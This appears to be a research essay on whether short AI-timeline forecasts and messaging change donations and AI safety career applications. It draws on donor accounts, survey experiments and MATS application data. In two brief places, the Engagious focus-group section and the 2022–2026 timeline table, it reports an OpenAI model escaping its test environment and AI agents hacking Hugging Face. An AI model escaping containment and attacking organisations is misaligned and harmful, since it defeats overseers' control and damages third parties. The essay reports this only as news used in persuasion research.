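The model covers only the speed of giving. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) reached the same conclusion about speed but chose a different cause, global health. ScienceMon is a biologist in their thirties who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge and followed AI closely for three years. They reasoned that if superintelligence went horribly, they wouldn't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need their help that badly, so they wanted to give quickly. They felt they had neither the technical skills nor firm enough views on policy to do anything about AI safety.

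A count of AI safety donations would not include this response, even though a short timeline prompted it. If the money ScienceMon brought forward would otherwise have gone to AI safety, the total would be lower, and the short timeline would appear to have reduced interest in AI safety.

Two replies disagree about whether to save. Caleb Maresca thought AI might replace most human labour and make existing wealth more important, while billions of people lost their income. Someone who saved now could then give more when the need was greater. This contradicts the model's assumption that money becomes useless after AGI. Tristan Cook, who had written about the timing of donations a few years earlier, guessed that capital probably wouldn't be useful by then and that faster giving made sense. He thought AGI would most likely lead to humans losing control or dying out, and that even a good outcome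 might look too strange for private fortunes to matter.

Jackson Wagner had earlier written that it seemed "almost like parody" for a funder who expected AGI soon to spend its money on quick welfare projects instead of preparing for AGI. When ScienceMon said the comment felt like a scolding, Wagner replied that he meant the largest donors, and that he admired anyone who gave to effective global health charities. The distinction matters because a major funder can pay for a new research organisation, while a biologist giving part of a salary may reasonably doubt that they can pick the right AI project. Wagner's compromise was to look for causes between global health and AGI preparation, such as getting AI-driven medical advances to poor countries quickly.

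### The Kaufmans' savings

Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia had given away half of their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave 81%, as Kaufman (2026) explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. That came to about $143,000 over the year, or $11,900 a month, while they drew about $6,400 a month from savings.

However, they gave much less in dollars than they used to. Kaufman left a large technology company in mid-2022 for a lower-paid job at a nonprofit, where he is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics. A charity that tracked only the size of the couple's gifts might think they had become less committed, even though they were giving a larger share of their income and he had changed jobs. The share is a better measure of their sacrifice, but it could also rise just because their income fell.

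Unlike the model, Kaufman considers when money will be useful to his own family as well as to charity. He reasons that long-term savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well. They would improve his family's lives only if the world stayed fairly normal, which he considers increasingly unlikely. A short timeline can therefore lead someone to give away more of their wealth, as well as to give it sooner.

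He also recorded his expectations before the change, which most donors don't do. In 2024 he gave about a 10% chance that AI, war or other major events would make everything weird by 2026. In 2026 he gave about a 55% chance that the world would change substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. The two questions differ, and he warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Still, they are better evidence that his expectations changed than a memory of being less worried.

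Kaufman points to the AI boom and to AI "not hitting a wall", and doesn't credit an essay or an appeal. He also expects people who made money in the boom to give more soon, and wants charities to be ready for them. His account shows that a belief about timing affected how much he gave, but he may have formed that belief from news about AI capabilities, other people's forecasts or both.

It also covers more than AI safety donations. Kaufman says he and his wife have lately given priority to political donations. His list of gifts includes $7,000 for Manny Rutinel's campaign in Colorado in March 2026 and $22,500 of salary he gave up at SecureBio, a biosecurity charity. A record of bank payments might not include that salary.

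One reader of Kaufman's post had recently front-loaded their donations, leaving very little in savings that they could easily spend. They had done this months before the post appeared, so it can't have caused their decision, though they said the Kaufmans had inspired them for years. Another reader, who had much smaller retirement savings than Kaufman, felt slightly anxious after reading about his and wondered whether to stop pushing themselves to donate more and build up a pension instead. If they did, the post would have reduced their giving.

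### Giving to a cause and believing a date

Other donors can strongly favour AI safety without relying on a particular date for AGI. Michael Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%. He chose the group mainly because few others do this work and it gets no support from grantmakers. He thinks people need to start working towards a halt now because one may soon be necessary, but most of his argument would still apply if AGI were twenty years away.

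Dickens says his priorities had mostly stayed the same since 2024, although AI had advanced considerably. As early as 2015, he had ranked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, as his second choice for donations. Someone who saw only the date of his 2025 gift could think it was a response to the latest forecasts.

Most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money set aside for charity until the donor chooses which charity receives it. A tax record might show the gift in the year he put money into the account, while PauseAI US would record it in the year the money arrived. If a new forecast persuaded him to empty the account, the charity's income would rise at once without any increase in the total he had set aside for charity.

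One of Dickens's readers gives the clearest report of a message influencing donations. The reader had given almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations, mainly Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous abilities of AI systems to policymakers. They said that Dickens's posts, especially the 2024 one, had inspired a large part of their donations, and they weren't sure where they would otherwise have given. So the posts probably affected where up to about $21,000 went. But the reader didn't say that the posts had increased their total giving, or that a forecast of AGI was what persuaded them.

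Some people working on AI safety urge donors to give now instead of waiting. They argue that new organisations need years to hire staff and earn trust, that political opportunities can disappear, and that early donors can influence which groups later funders support. Some of this advice is for people with shares in AI companies, who could sell them or borrow against future gifts. In the logarithmic model, the prospect of giving more later if the shares keep rising is no reason to wait, because the return cancels out. If the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a higher expected return justifies giving a smaller fraction now.

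A shareholder might also sell for reasons unrelated to a deadline. One of Dickens's readers had become wary of AI safety advocates whose savings depended on the AI boom. The reader had about 15% of their own money in technology shares and admitted to sometimes hoping the boom would continue. If this reader sold the shares and donated the proceeds, they might be trying to remove a conflict of interest. A higher share price would make the gift larger whatever their reason.

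### Fundraisers that stress urgency

A fundraiser should be a simpler case than a donor's whole career, because the charity knows what it asked for and when. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asks for $3.9 million to expand the charity's work and fund it until June 2027, or $2.4 million to cover only its existing plans. The charity calls funding "unusually helpful at the moment" because it is in the middle of hiring and might otherwise have to turn away good researchers. The urgency of this AI appeal comes from the hiring round rather than from a predicted date for AGI.

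The fundraiser doesn't report how much people gave in response. Even a final total would be hard to interpret, because Longview and Coefficient had endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to their own donors, some of whom might have given without reading the appeal. To estimate the appeal's effect, Forethought would need at least to separate those donors from people who found the fundraiser on their own, and compare donors' gifts with what they had given before.

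Matching offers also give donors a reason to give quickly. In its 2025 round, SFF promised to match up to about $1.4 million in donations to MIRI, and according to Dickens the offer lasted until the end of the year. MIRI also published a widely read book that year about the dangers of superintelligence. A donor who gave that December might have been worried about AGI, impressed by the book, or keen to claim the match before it expired.

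SFF could publish useful figures because it offered matches to only some charities, and at different rates. If it reported how much each charity claimed and when, researchers could see whether gifts clustered before the deadline. They would still have to account for charities choosing whether to ask for a match, since those with the most loyal donors had the most reason to ask.

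## Randomised experiments on timelines and AI risk messages

Donors can rarely say how much they would have given without reading a particular forecast, but a randomised experiment can estimate this for a group. Researchers have tested messages about AI this way several times, nearly always on the general public. In one experiment, two researchers varied the predicted date of AI's arrival. Making the date more than thirty years earlier made no reliable difference to how worried people were.

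### One text with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030, and the third in 2060. The control group received no information about timelines.

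Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as limiting automation, paying for retraining and introducing a universal basic income.

Earlier dates generally did not raise worry about job loss or support for any of these policies. As a group, people who read any of the three texts were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. In separate comparisons with the control group, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the university's own account of the study. Near the start of that account, the university writes that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", which conflicts with the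 article's abstract and with the university's later statement that people who read about imminent AI were not significantly more alarmed than people who read a distant date.

The three texts made the same prediction but gave different years, so comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group isolates the effect of the date. Comparing the 2026 group with the control group doesn't, because the 2026 group also read about experts and threatened jobs. Reading that AI could replace nurses might worry someone whatever the predicted year. The higher concern across the three groups of readers combined therefore shows that a text about AI and jobs can raise concern, but it isn't evidence that the predicted date can.

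The participants mostly kept their own forecasts. Those who read about the rapid development of AI predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reports no meaningful change in when they expected job losses. Menon and Zhang therefore measured the effect of being told a date, which can be much smaller than the effect of believing one. A charity needs to know the effect of being told when it decides what to put in its newsletter. The experiment is less informative about someone like Jeff Kaufman, who acted on a forecast he already believed.

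### What 610 people per group can show

An experiment of this size could miss a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. The smallest difference between two groups that researchers can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. The answer is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, and the 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold for significance. For two groups of 610, the formula gives 0.16. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about 0.2 points, as if one person in five had moved up one step.

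That is fairly sensitive compared with how much opinion changes on its own. The rise in Americans' worry about AI that Rethink Priorities found between April 2023 and early 2025 works out at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment would probably have detected a rise half that size from replacing 2060 with 2026.

Only the 2060 text had a significant effect on its own. This doesn't establish that distant dates worry people more than near ones, because all three texts could have had nearly the same effect. The invented numbers below, for a single measure of worry, reproduce the published pattern with nearly equal effects.

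| Comparison | Difference in worry (standard deviations, invented) | Difference needed for significance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 text and control | 0.08 | 0.11 | No |
| 2030 text and control | 0.09 | 0.11 | No |
| 2060 text and control | 0.14 | 0.11 | Yes |
| All three texts and control | 0.10 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2060 text and 2026 text | 0.06 | 0.11 | No |

The effect of the 2060 text is just above the significance threshold, and the effects of the other two are just below it. Combining the three texts gives a group of 1,830, which lowers the threshold enough for the average effect to count as significant. Chance could easily produce a larger difference than the one between the 2060 and 2026 texts. The safest conclusion from the published results is that the date made little difference.

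### Why the earlier dates didn't raise worry

One possible reason, which UC Merced mentions, is that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang also call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", so perhaps no short text could have changed them. A third possibility is that people already thought AGI was close and learned nothing new from an early date. These explanations lead to different predictions about the texts.

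| Explanation | 2026 text | 2060 text | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People disbelieved the early dates | Little or no extra worry | Some extra worry | Yes |
| People's views were fixed | No extra worry | No extra worry | Not for concern, which rose when the texts were pooled |
| People already expected AGI soon | Some extra worry from reading about jobs | Less worry than the 2026 text, because the date would reassure them | Poorly, since 2060 did not reassure people |

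Disbelief fits best, and it would have been reasonable. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish study of public expectations, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who together gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The study notes that these machines would also have to be cheaper than people, which is a higher bar than threatening many jobs. Still, the text that said experts expected such AI in 2026 gave an unusually early forecast, and 2060 was well after the researchers' middle estimate. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so nobody can check whether the participants who believed the 2026 text worried more.

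The idea that people's views are fixed fits the evidence on policy better. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers or reduce their opposition to globalisation. But other experimenters have changed views on AI regulation with a single article. People may have long-standing opinions about welfare payments but hardly any about how a government should supervise AI, which would make them easier to persuade about AI.

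There is good evidence that many Americans already gave early dates for advanced AI when asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, by the nonprofit Sentience Institute, the median estimate was two years for the first AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Respondents could also answer that a milestone had already arrived or would never arrive, and the medians appear to cover only those who gave a number of years. In an older survey, GovAI's *Trend across time* found that the median American gave a 54% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years.

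I would not read those numbers as considered forecasts.

Experts usually treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly equivalent, but AIMS respondents' forecasts for the two were three years apart. According to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, a fifth of respondents also thought that some AIs were already sentient. Swedes were divided on whether AGI would emerge at all. Someone who answers "two years" to an unfamiliar question may not have based any plans on that answer, in which case reading a different estimate would probably change little about what they do.

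Two experiments on related subjects also found little effect from changing the date. GovAI asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, randomly specifying a period of ten, twenty or fifty years, or none. Agreement seemed to rise slightly with longer periods, but the differences were not significant. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* tested how 700 Republicans responded to descriptions of natural disasters that varied in several respects at once. Participants favoured climate action more when the disasters were more severe or struck people like themselves. Moving a disaster closer in time generally had no significant effect. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, an appeal might gain more from describing who would be hurt than from giving an earlier year.

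### Fearful and hopeful articles

Messages about AI risk can change opinions even when the timeline doesn't vary between them. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. All three articles described AI as advancing rapidly and explained how people might misuse it or lose control of it. One focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

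The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, or about 27 and 6 people if the groups were equal in size. It had this effect even though readers found it less credible, which made the effect smaller. This supports the suggestion that Menon and Zhang's 2026 text had less effect because people doubted it.

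All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also somewhat more likely than the control group to intend to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months.

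Johanna warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. A commenter added that because each emotion was represented by only one article, something other than the emotion could have caused the differences. The dissertation is still the most informative of the small studies because it had an untreated control group.

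The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran an earlier study without a control group. Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them a video or article, and asked again. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that the average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Some participants may have given a higher number because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and without a control group nobody can tell how many. One reader also objected that the study's main measure grouped people who became less worried with those whose views didn't change, so it would hide a message that backfired.

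Noah Wilson's pilot produced even more impressive percentages from a weaker design. In Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*,

In Wilson's study, 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts and then rated how much it had changed their minds. 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. But the form had three options for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned, and people who have just read a persuasive text for a researcher may feel they ought to have learned something. Wilson concluded that public concern is "highly tractable", a much stronger claim than the design can support.

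The pilot was also too small to rank the texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four texts were not significant. With about 25 readers per text, Wilson could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, five times the smallest gap that Menon and Zhang could detect.

### A ranking of messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans choose between messages instead of rating them. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling.

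The jobs theme scored highest on average, the children theme also did well, and existential risk came last. The researchers call existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception matters for recruitment because many people who enter AI safety through courses and fellowships are young.

A forced choice can show which message people prefer, but not whether any message works. Suppose that messages about jobs, children and extinction would lead 10%, 9% and 8% of readers to sign a petition. People might pick the extinction message last nearly every time, though it would get almost as many signatures as the others. The scores would look the same if all the messages put people off and the extinction message did so slightly more. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a group that saw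 no message, so they couldn't distinguish these cases. Even their best theme may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers suggest that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios feel unrealistic because most people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. They didn't test this, since none of their themes compared an early date with a late one. Results for catastrophe messages were less discouraging in a larger experiment with over 10,000 participants. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that reading about future catastrophes raised concern, although people remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

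### Incidents and hands-on use

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that news about what AI has done may persuade people whom warnings do not. Engagious, a research firm, played messages on AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script supported its case for catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

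Engagious didn't assign participants to the two scripts at random and also changed other parts of the script, so the difference might not come from the attack. But most participants hadn't heard about the attack until Engagious told them, so this capability news affected them only because it was in a message. A campaign that relays such news could deserve credit for the response even if people were persuaded entirely by the news, which makes it even harder to divide the credit between messages and AI progress.

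Using AI can affect people differently from reading about it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. These participants did not feel more at risk and came to view the technology more positively, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Menon and Zhang, by contrast, found more concern and no change in policy views. Researchers therefore can't assume that a message must raise worry to change anything else, or that raising worry will change anything else.

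The largest recent experiment on AI and automation also concerns politics. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Like the others, it sampled the general public rather than people deciding whether to fund AI safety or work in it.

### From worry to action

People often don't do what they intend to do because they forget, find that it takes more time or money than they expected, or never get a suitable opportunity. Webb and Sheeran found that behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention. At that ratio, a message that raised people's intention to apply for AI safety jobs by 0.16 standard deviations would change their behaviour by about 0.09 standard deviations.

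An effect that small can still matter when few people would otherwise act. Suppose 1% of a newsletter's readers would apply for an AI safety job without any appeal. An increase of 0.09 standard deviations would raise that share to about 1.9%. Among 10,000 readers, that would mean almost 90 extra applications, a noticeable number for such a small field. But in an experiment with 610 people per group, it would mean about 6 applications in one group and 11 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A message could therefore have no visible effect on the average American's worry and still have an important effect on a few people's careers.

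None of these experiments recorded a donation to AI safety, an application or a change of job. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed to move closer to real behaviour. In Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*,

 the plan was to test how messages about different AI harms affected tangible actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, on about 1,600 people in the United States and Britain. Two weeks before the deadline in December 2025, the proposal had attracted no money towards its minimum of $25,000. Even a successful trial would have left a long way to go from a signature to a new career.

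The participants in these experiments are as much of a problem as the outcomes measured. Online panels can be unrepresentative. In a comment on Georgiadis's study, which used Prolific, Peter Wildeford pointed out that 74% of the platform's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. But a representative sample would be no better for studying recruitment. If 100,000 American adults were seriously considering work in AI safety, a random sample of 2,440 would include about one of them.

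That person might respond very differently from the other 2,439. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, themselves included, and think this makes the community unusual. Someone who already follows AI forecasts may also know how to act on a predicted date, for example by skipping a degree or giving away savings sooner. But she has probably seen dozens of these dates already, so one more article might affect her even less than it affects someone new to the subject.

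## Telling messages apart from AI progress in the historical record

Historical records, unlike the experiments on AI messages, cover people who were deciding whether to donate or apply for a job. But these people saw new AI models and short-timeline messages over the same years, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A few episodes come close to separating them because only a new model or only an appeal came out at the time.

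### How AI progress reaches people

A new AI model can lead to a job application or a donation in several ways. Someone may try the model and draw her own conclusions. A forecaster may try it, expect AGI sooner and write an essay that she reads. The model may raise the value of an AI company's shares, which gives its shareholders more money to donate. The model also attracts press coverage, where she may read about the model, the essay or both. These routes also affect one another, since a rich donor can pay for more essays and a popular essay can become news.

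AI progress is therefore a confounder. It influences both the messages and the outcome, so the two can rise together even if no applicant has read an essay.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the history of forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the writers of *AI 2027*. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2021, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060, meaning he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. He moved the median to about 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better than he had expected on a mathematics test and a test of general knowledge. By January 2024 it was 2038, probably because of further progress such as OpenAI's GPT-4, though he doesn't remember exactly why. He moved it to 2035 in mid-2024, which he thinks was partly because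 he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Both AI progress and other people's beliefs therefore seem to have influenced the message he later helped to write.

### Three readings of the same growth

There are three plausible readings of the growth in AI safety donations and applications since 2022:

- **Progress did it.** People saw what AI could do, and would have given or applied in about the same numbers without any appeals. Emily Oehlsen and Jeff Kaufman both explain their decisions largely in this way.
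- **Messaging did it.** Most people who see a new model feel no need to act, and appeals persuaded some of them that time was short. In support of this, the American public had access to the same models, but its worry about AI barely rose between summer 2024 and early 2025.
- **Messages carried the progress.** New models gave advocates something to point to, and advocates explained what the models implied and what people could do about it. Neither would have achieved much alone.

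If people learned about AI progress through the messages, the effects of progress and messaging don't simply add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fellowship would have received the following numbers of applications in four versions of the same year.

| | Without short-timeline messaging | With short-timeline messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Without new models | 100 | 110 |
| With new models | 120 | 180 |

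The fellowship receives 180 applications. With neither the new models nor the messaging, it would have received 100. Without the messaging alone, it would have received 120, so the messaging accounts for 60 applications. Without the new models alone, it would have received 110, so the models account for 70. These effects add up to 130, but applications rose by only 80. The difference is 50 applicants who would not have applied without both, and who are therefore counted in each effect.

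The growth then can't be split into a percentage caused by progress and a remainder caused by messaging, because some applications depended on both. If nobody would have written the messages without the new models, all 80 extra applications depended on progress, and 60 of them also depended on messaging.

The overlap can also make both causes look weak. If many people would respond to either a model or an essay, having both might produce only 125 applications. Removing the messaging would then reduce applications by 5, and removing the models would reduce them by 15, although the two together added 25.

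Each of these cases has a definite answer to how many fewer people would have applied without the messaging, given the models that companies actually released. In the table, it is 60. A charity can act on this number because it can choose whether to publish an appeal, but not whether OpenAI releases a model. Estimating the number from history requires a period when messaging changed but the news did not.

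### Messages and releases, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | News |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | News |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction | Warning without a date |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 and demonstrates o3, models trained to reason at length | News |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company knows how to build AGI | Company forecast |
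| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its focus on AGI | Message |
| 3 April 2025 | AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* | Message |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | News |
| July 2025 | 80,000 Hours publishes its video about *AI 2027* | Message |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | News |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo says "around 2030" | Later forecast |
| Winter holidays, 2025–26 | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, goes viral | News |
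| 6 January 2026 | The Guardian reports Kokotajlo's later forecast | Later forecast |
| February 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI release major models on the same day, and experts shorten their timelines | News and forecasts |
| July–September 2026 | AI agents attack Hugging Face, OpenAI pauses training, and company leaders call for a slower pace | News and warnings |

Some entries in the table don't count as short-timeline messaging. Altman, for example, wasn't asking anyone to donate or move into AI safety, though an advocate could quote him in an appeal the next day.

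### ChatGPT: news without an appeal

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without giving a date for AGI or asking for donations. If AI progress directly affects donations and career choices, some people should have responded within weeks. If people need a message first, they should have responded later, after advocates had written about what ChatGPT meant.

Advocates and forecasters reacted quickly to AI progress. ChatGPT's release "vastly accelerated" expert timelines, according to a Guardian story quoted by Briefly, a news digest. By the time MATS opened applications for summer 2023, ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and GPT-4 for several weeks. MATS received almost five times the estimated number of applications for the previous summer, which is consistent with all three readings.

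80,000 Hours may have better data, because people can ask it for career advice at any time of year. Its annual totals are too coarse to show timing, but weekly counts from November 2022 to March 2023 would show whether requests rose before advocates had written much about ChatGPT. A jump in early December would be good evidence that news alone prompted people to seek advice. If there was no jump, that would be weaker evidence against such an effect, since people can take months to consider a career change. FTX's collapse that November could also have discouraged people from contacting an organisation with roots in effective altruism.

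### *AI 2027*: a message without a new model

*AI 2027* comes closest to the opposite case. Its writers started the first draft in January 2024, so its publication date probably depended more on when they finished than on the release of any particular model.

AI 2027 also presented a shorter timeline than its writers' median forecasts, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance. Kokotajlo, the lead writer, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The scenario followed the year they thought most likely, which was earlier. According to AI Futures Project, some newspapers wrongly implied that the writers had been confident about 2027. Readers could therefore receive a stronger short-timeline message just as Kokotajlo's forecast was getting longer.

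The AI 2027 scenario reached a large audience. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* that almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks and 166,000 watched one interview. Team members also appeared on popular podcasts and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

AI Futures Project (2025) reports on its fundraising page that by September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from SFF and $3.05 million from private donors. This money came after the message, but some of these donors may already have planned to support the team. One donor, Neel Nanda, gave a small amount partly because the scenario impressed him, although AI advances substantially faster in it than he predicted. A short-timeline message can therefore attract a donation from someone who doesn't accept its timeline.

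There is much less evidence on careers. Two people told AI Futures Project that its tabletop exercise, in which 8 to 14 players act out the arrival of AGI, had led them to shift their career path. The team had run about 35 exercises, with roughly 280 to 490 places in total. More players may have changed direction without telling anyone. Players also spent about four hours role-playing, which is very different from reading a website.

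*AI 2027* directs its readers to jobs and training. AI Futures Project's *About Us* recommends MATS, an AI governance course and two policy fellowships to people who want to get involved. If one in 10,000 visitors had applied to MATS, a million visitors would have produced 100 applications, about 7% of the total for summer 2025. MATS's figures would not include visitors who chose the other three programmes.

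### One month in spring 2025

MATS accepted applications from 19 March to 18 April 2025. On 20 March, Niel Bowerman wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI by 2030 was plausible. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April and the o3 model on 16 April.

The total of 1,454 completed applications can't show which of these events mattered. With daily counts, an event study could compare the days just before an event with the days just after it. The main difficulty is that people tend to apply shortly before a deadline. In the invented example below, an earlier round shows how quickly applications normally increase the same number of days before the deadline.

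| | 27 March to 2 April | 3 to 9 April | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 120 | 180 | 50% |
| Earlier round, same number of days before its deadline | 100 | 140 | 40% |

Applications rose from 120 to 180 in the week *AI 2027* came out. A 40% rise, as in the earlier round, would have brought them to 168 anyway. The scenario's apparent effect is therefore 12 applications, but chance could easily move that estimate by about 60 in either direction. This comparison could miss an effect as large as 4% of that spring's applications.

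A sudden jump in MATS applications on 3 April, much steeper than in earlier rounds, would be good evidence that *AI 2027* caused some people to apply then. But those people might have been planning to apply by 18 April anyway, in which case the rush at the end would be smaller. To find out if *AI 2027* led to extra applications, MATS would need to check whether the total for the whole month was higher than expected.

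The date someone began an application would be more useful than the date they submitted it. Applicants had to complete a general form and then apply to individual mentors, whose questions could be "quite hard" (MATS, 2025), so someone who began on 21 March might not submit until the last day. Nanda's applicants would have to be left out because he closed his applications earlier than most mentors did.

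o3 is almost impossible to study with these counts. Its release coincided with the final rush, and someone who first thought of applying on 16 April had two days to answer the mentors' questions. Any effect would probably show up in the next round. 80,000 Hours' announcement has the opposite problem, since there was only one day of applications before it. Applications in the first week would also include people who had been waiting for MATS to open.

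Another approach is to look at how applicants reached MATS's website. A MATS mailing-list reminder for summer 2026 used a link with a label that identified the list. If MATS used such labels in 2025, or recorded which websites sent it visitors, it could count the applicants who arrived from *AI 2027*. That count would miss readers who later found MATS through a search engine, and it would include people who had already decided to apply when they clicked the link in the scenario.

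The mentors applicants chose could help explain an increase in applications. Staff from AI Futures Project were among the possible mentors for fellows in summer 2025. If the extra applicants mostly chose them, the scenario may have made people want to work with its writers. A more general sense of urgency would be more likely if the extra applicants chose mentors across many subjects.

Extra applications wouldn't necessarily lead to extra careers, either. Mentors ranked only 6.2% of first-time applicants for summer 2026 as candidates they might take, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). At that rate, they would have ranked about four of 60 extra first-time applicants, and those four would still have had to compete for a limited number of places.

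### When forecasts lengthened

Messages and AI progress diverged for longer in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the mood in the AI world as acutely urgent in February 2025 and relatively calm by October. Epoch AI found no slowdown in how fast the best models improved over that time.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, recorded part of the change in its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The question requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and an old video game. This standard is easier to meet than most definitions of AGI.

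| Forecast on | Median date | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 (Metaculus) | 21 October 2027 | 32 months |
| 31 August 2025 (Metaculus) | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 (Metaculus) | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 (Metaculus) | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 (Metaculus) | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date moved 16 months later. Because 11 months had passed, the expected wait grew by only about five months. Someone deciding whether to start a two-year degree would have had almost the same reason to hurry in both years.

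Different forecasts also moved differently. On Metaculus's more demanding question about a "general AI system", the median moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours. But the median was already July 2032 by 22 February 2025, so a year of that delay seems to have come before *AI 2027* was published. By July 2026 the median had moved earlier again, to October 2032, while the median for "weakly general AI" had moved later.

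Forecasters lengthened their timelines in this period mostly because of news about AI capabilities, so the period is not ideal for separating the effects of messaging from those of AI progress. 80,000 Hours explains that reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and coding, but had not improved as much at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of their gains also seemed to come from letting them think for longer, which would be too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. AI was still improving, but less than some people had hoped.

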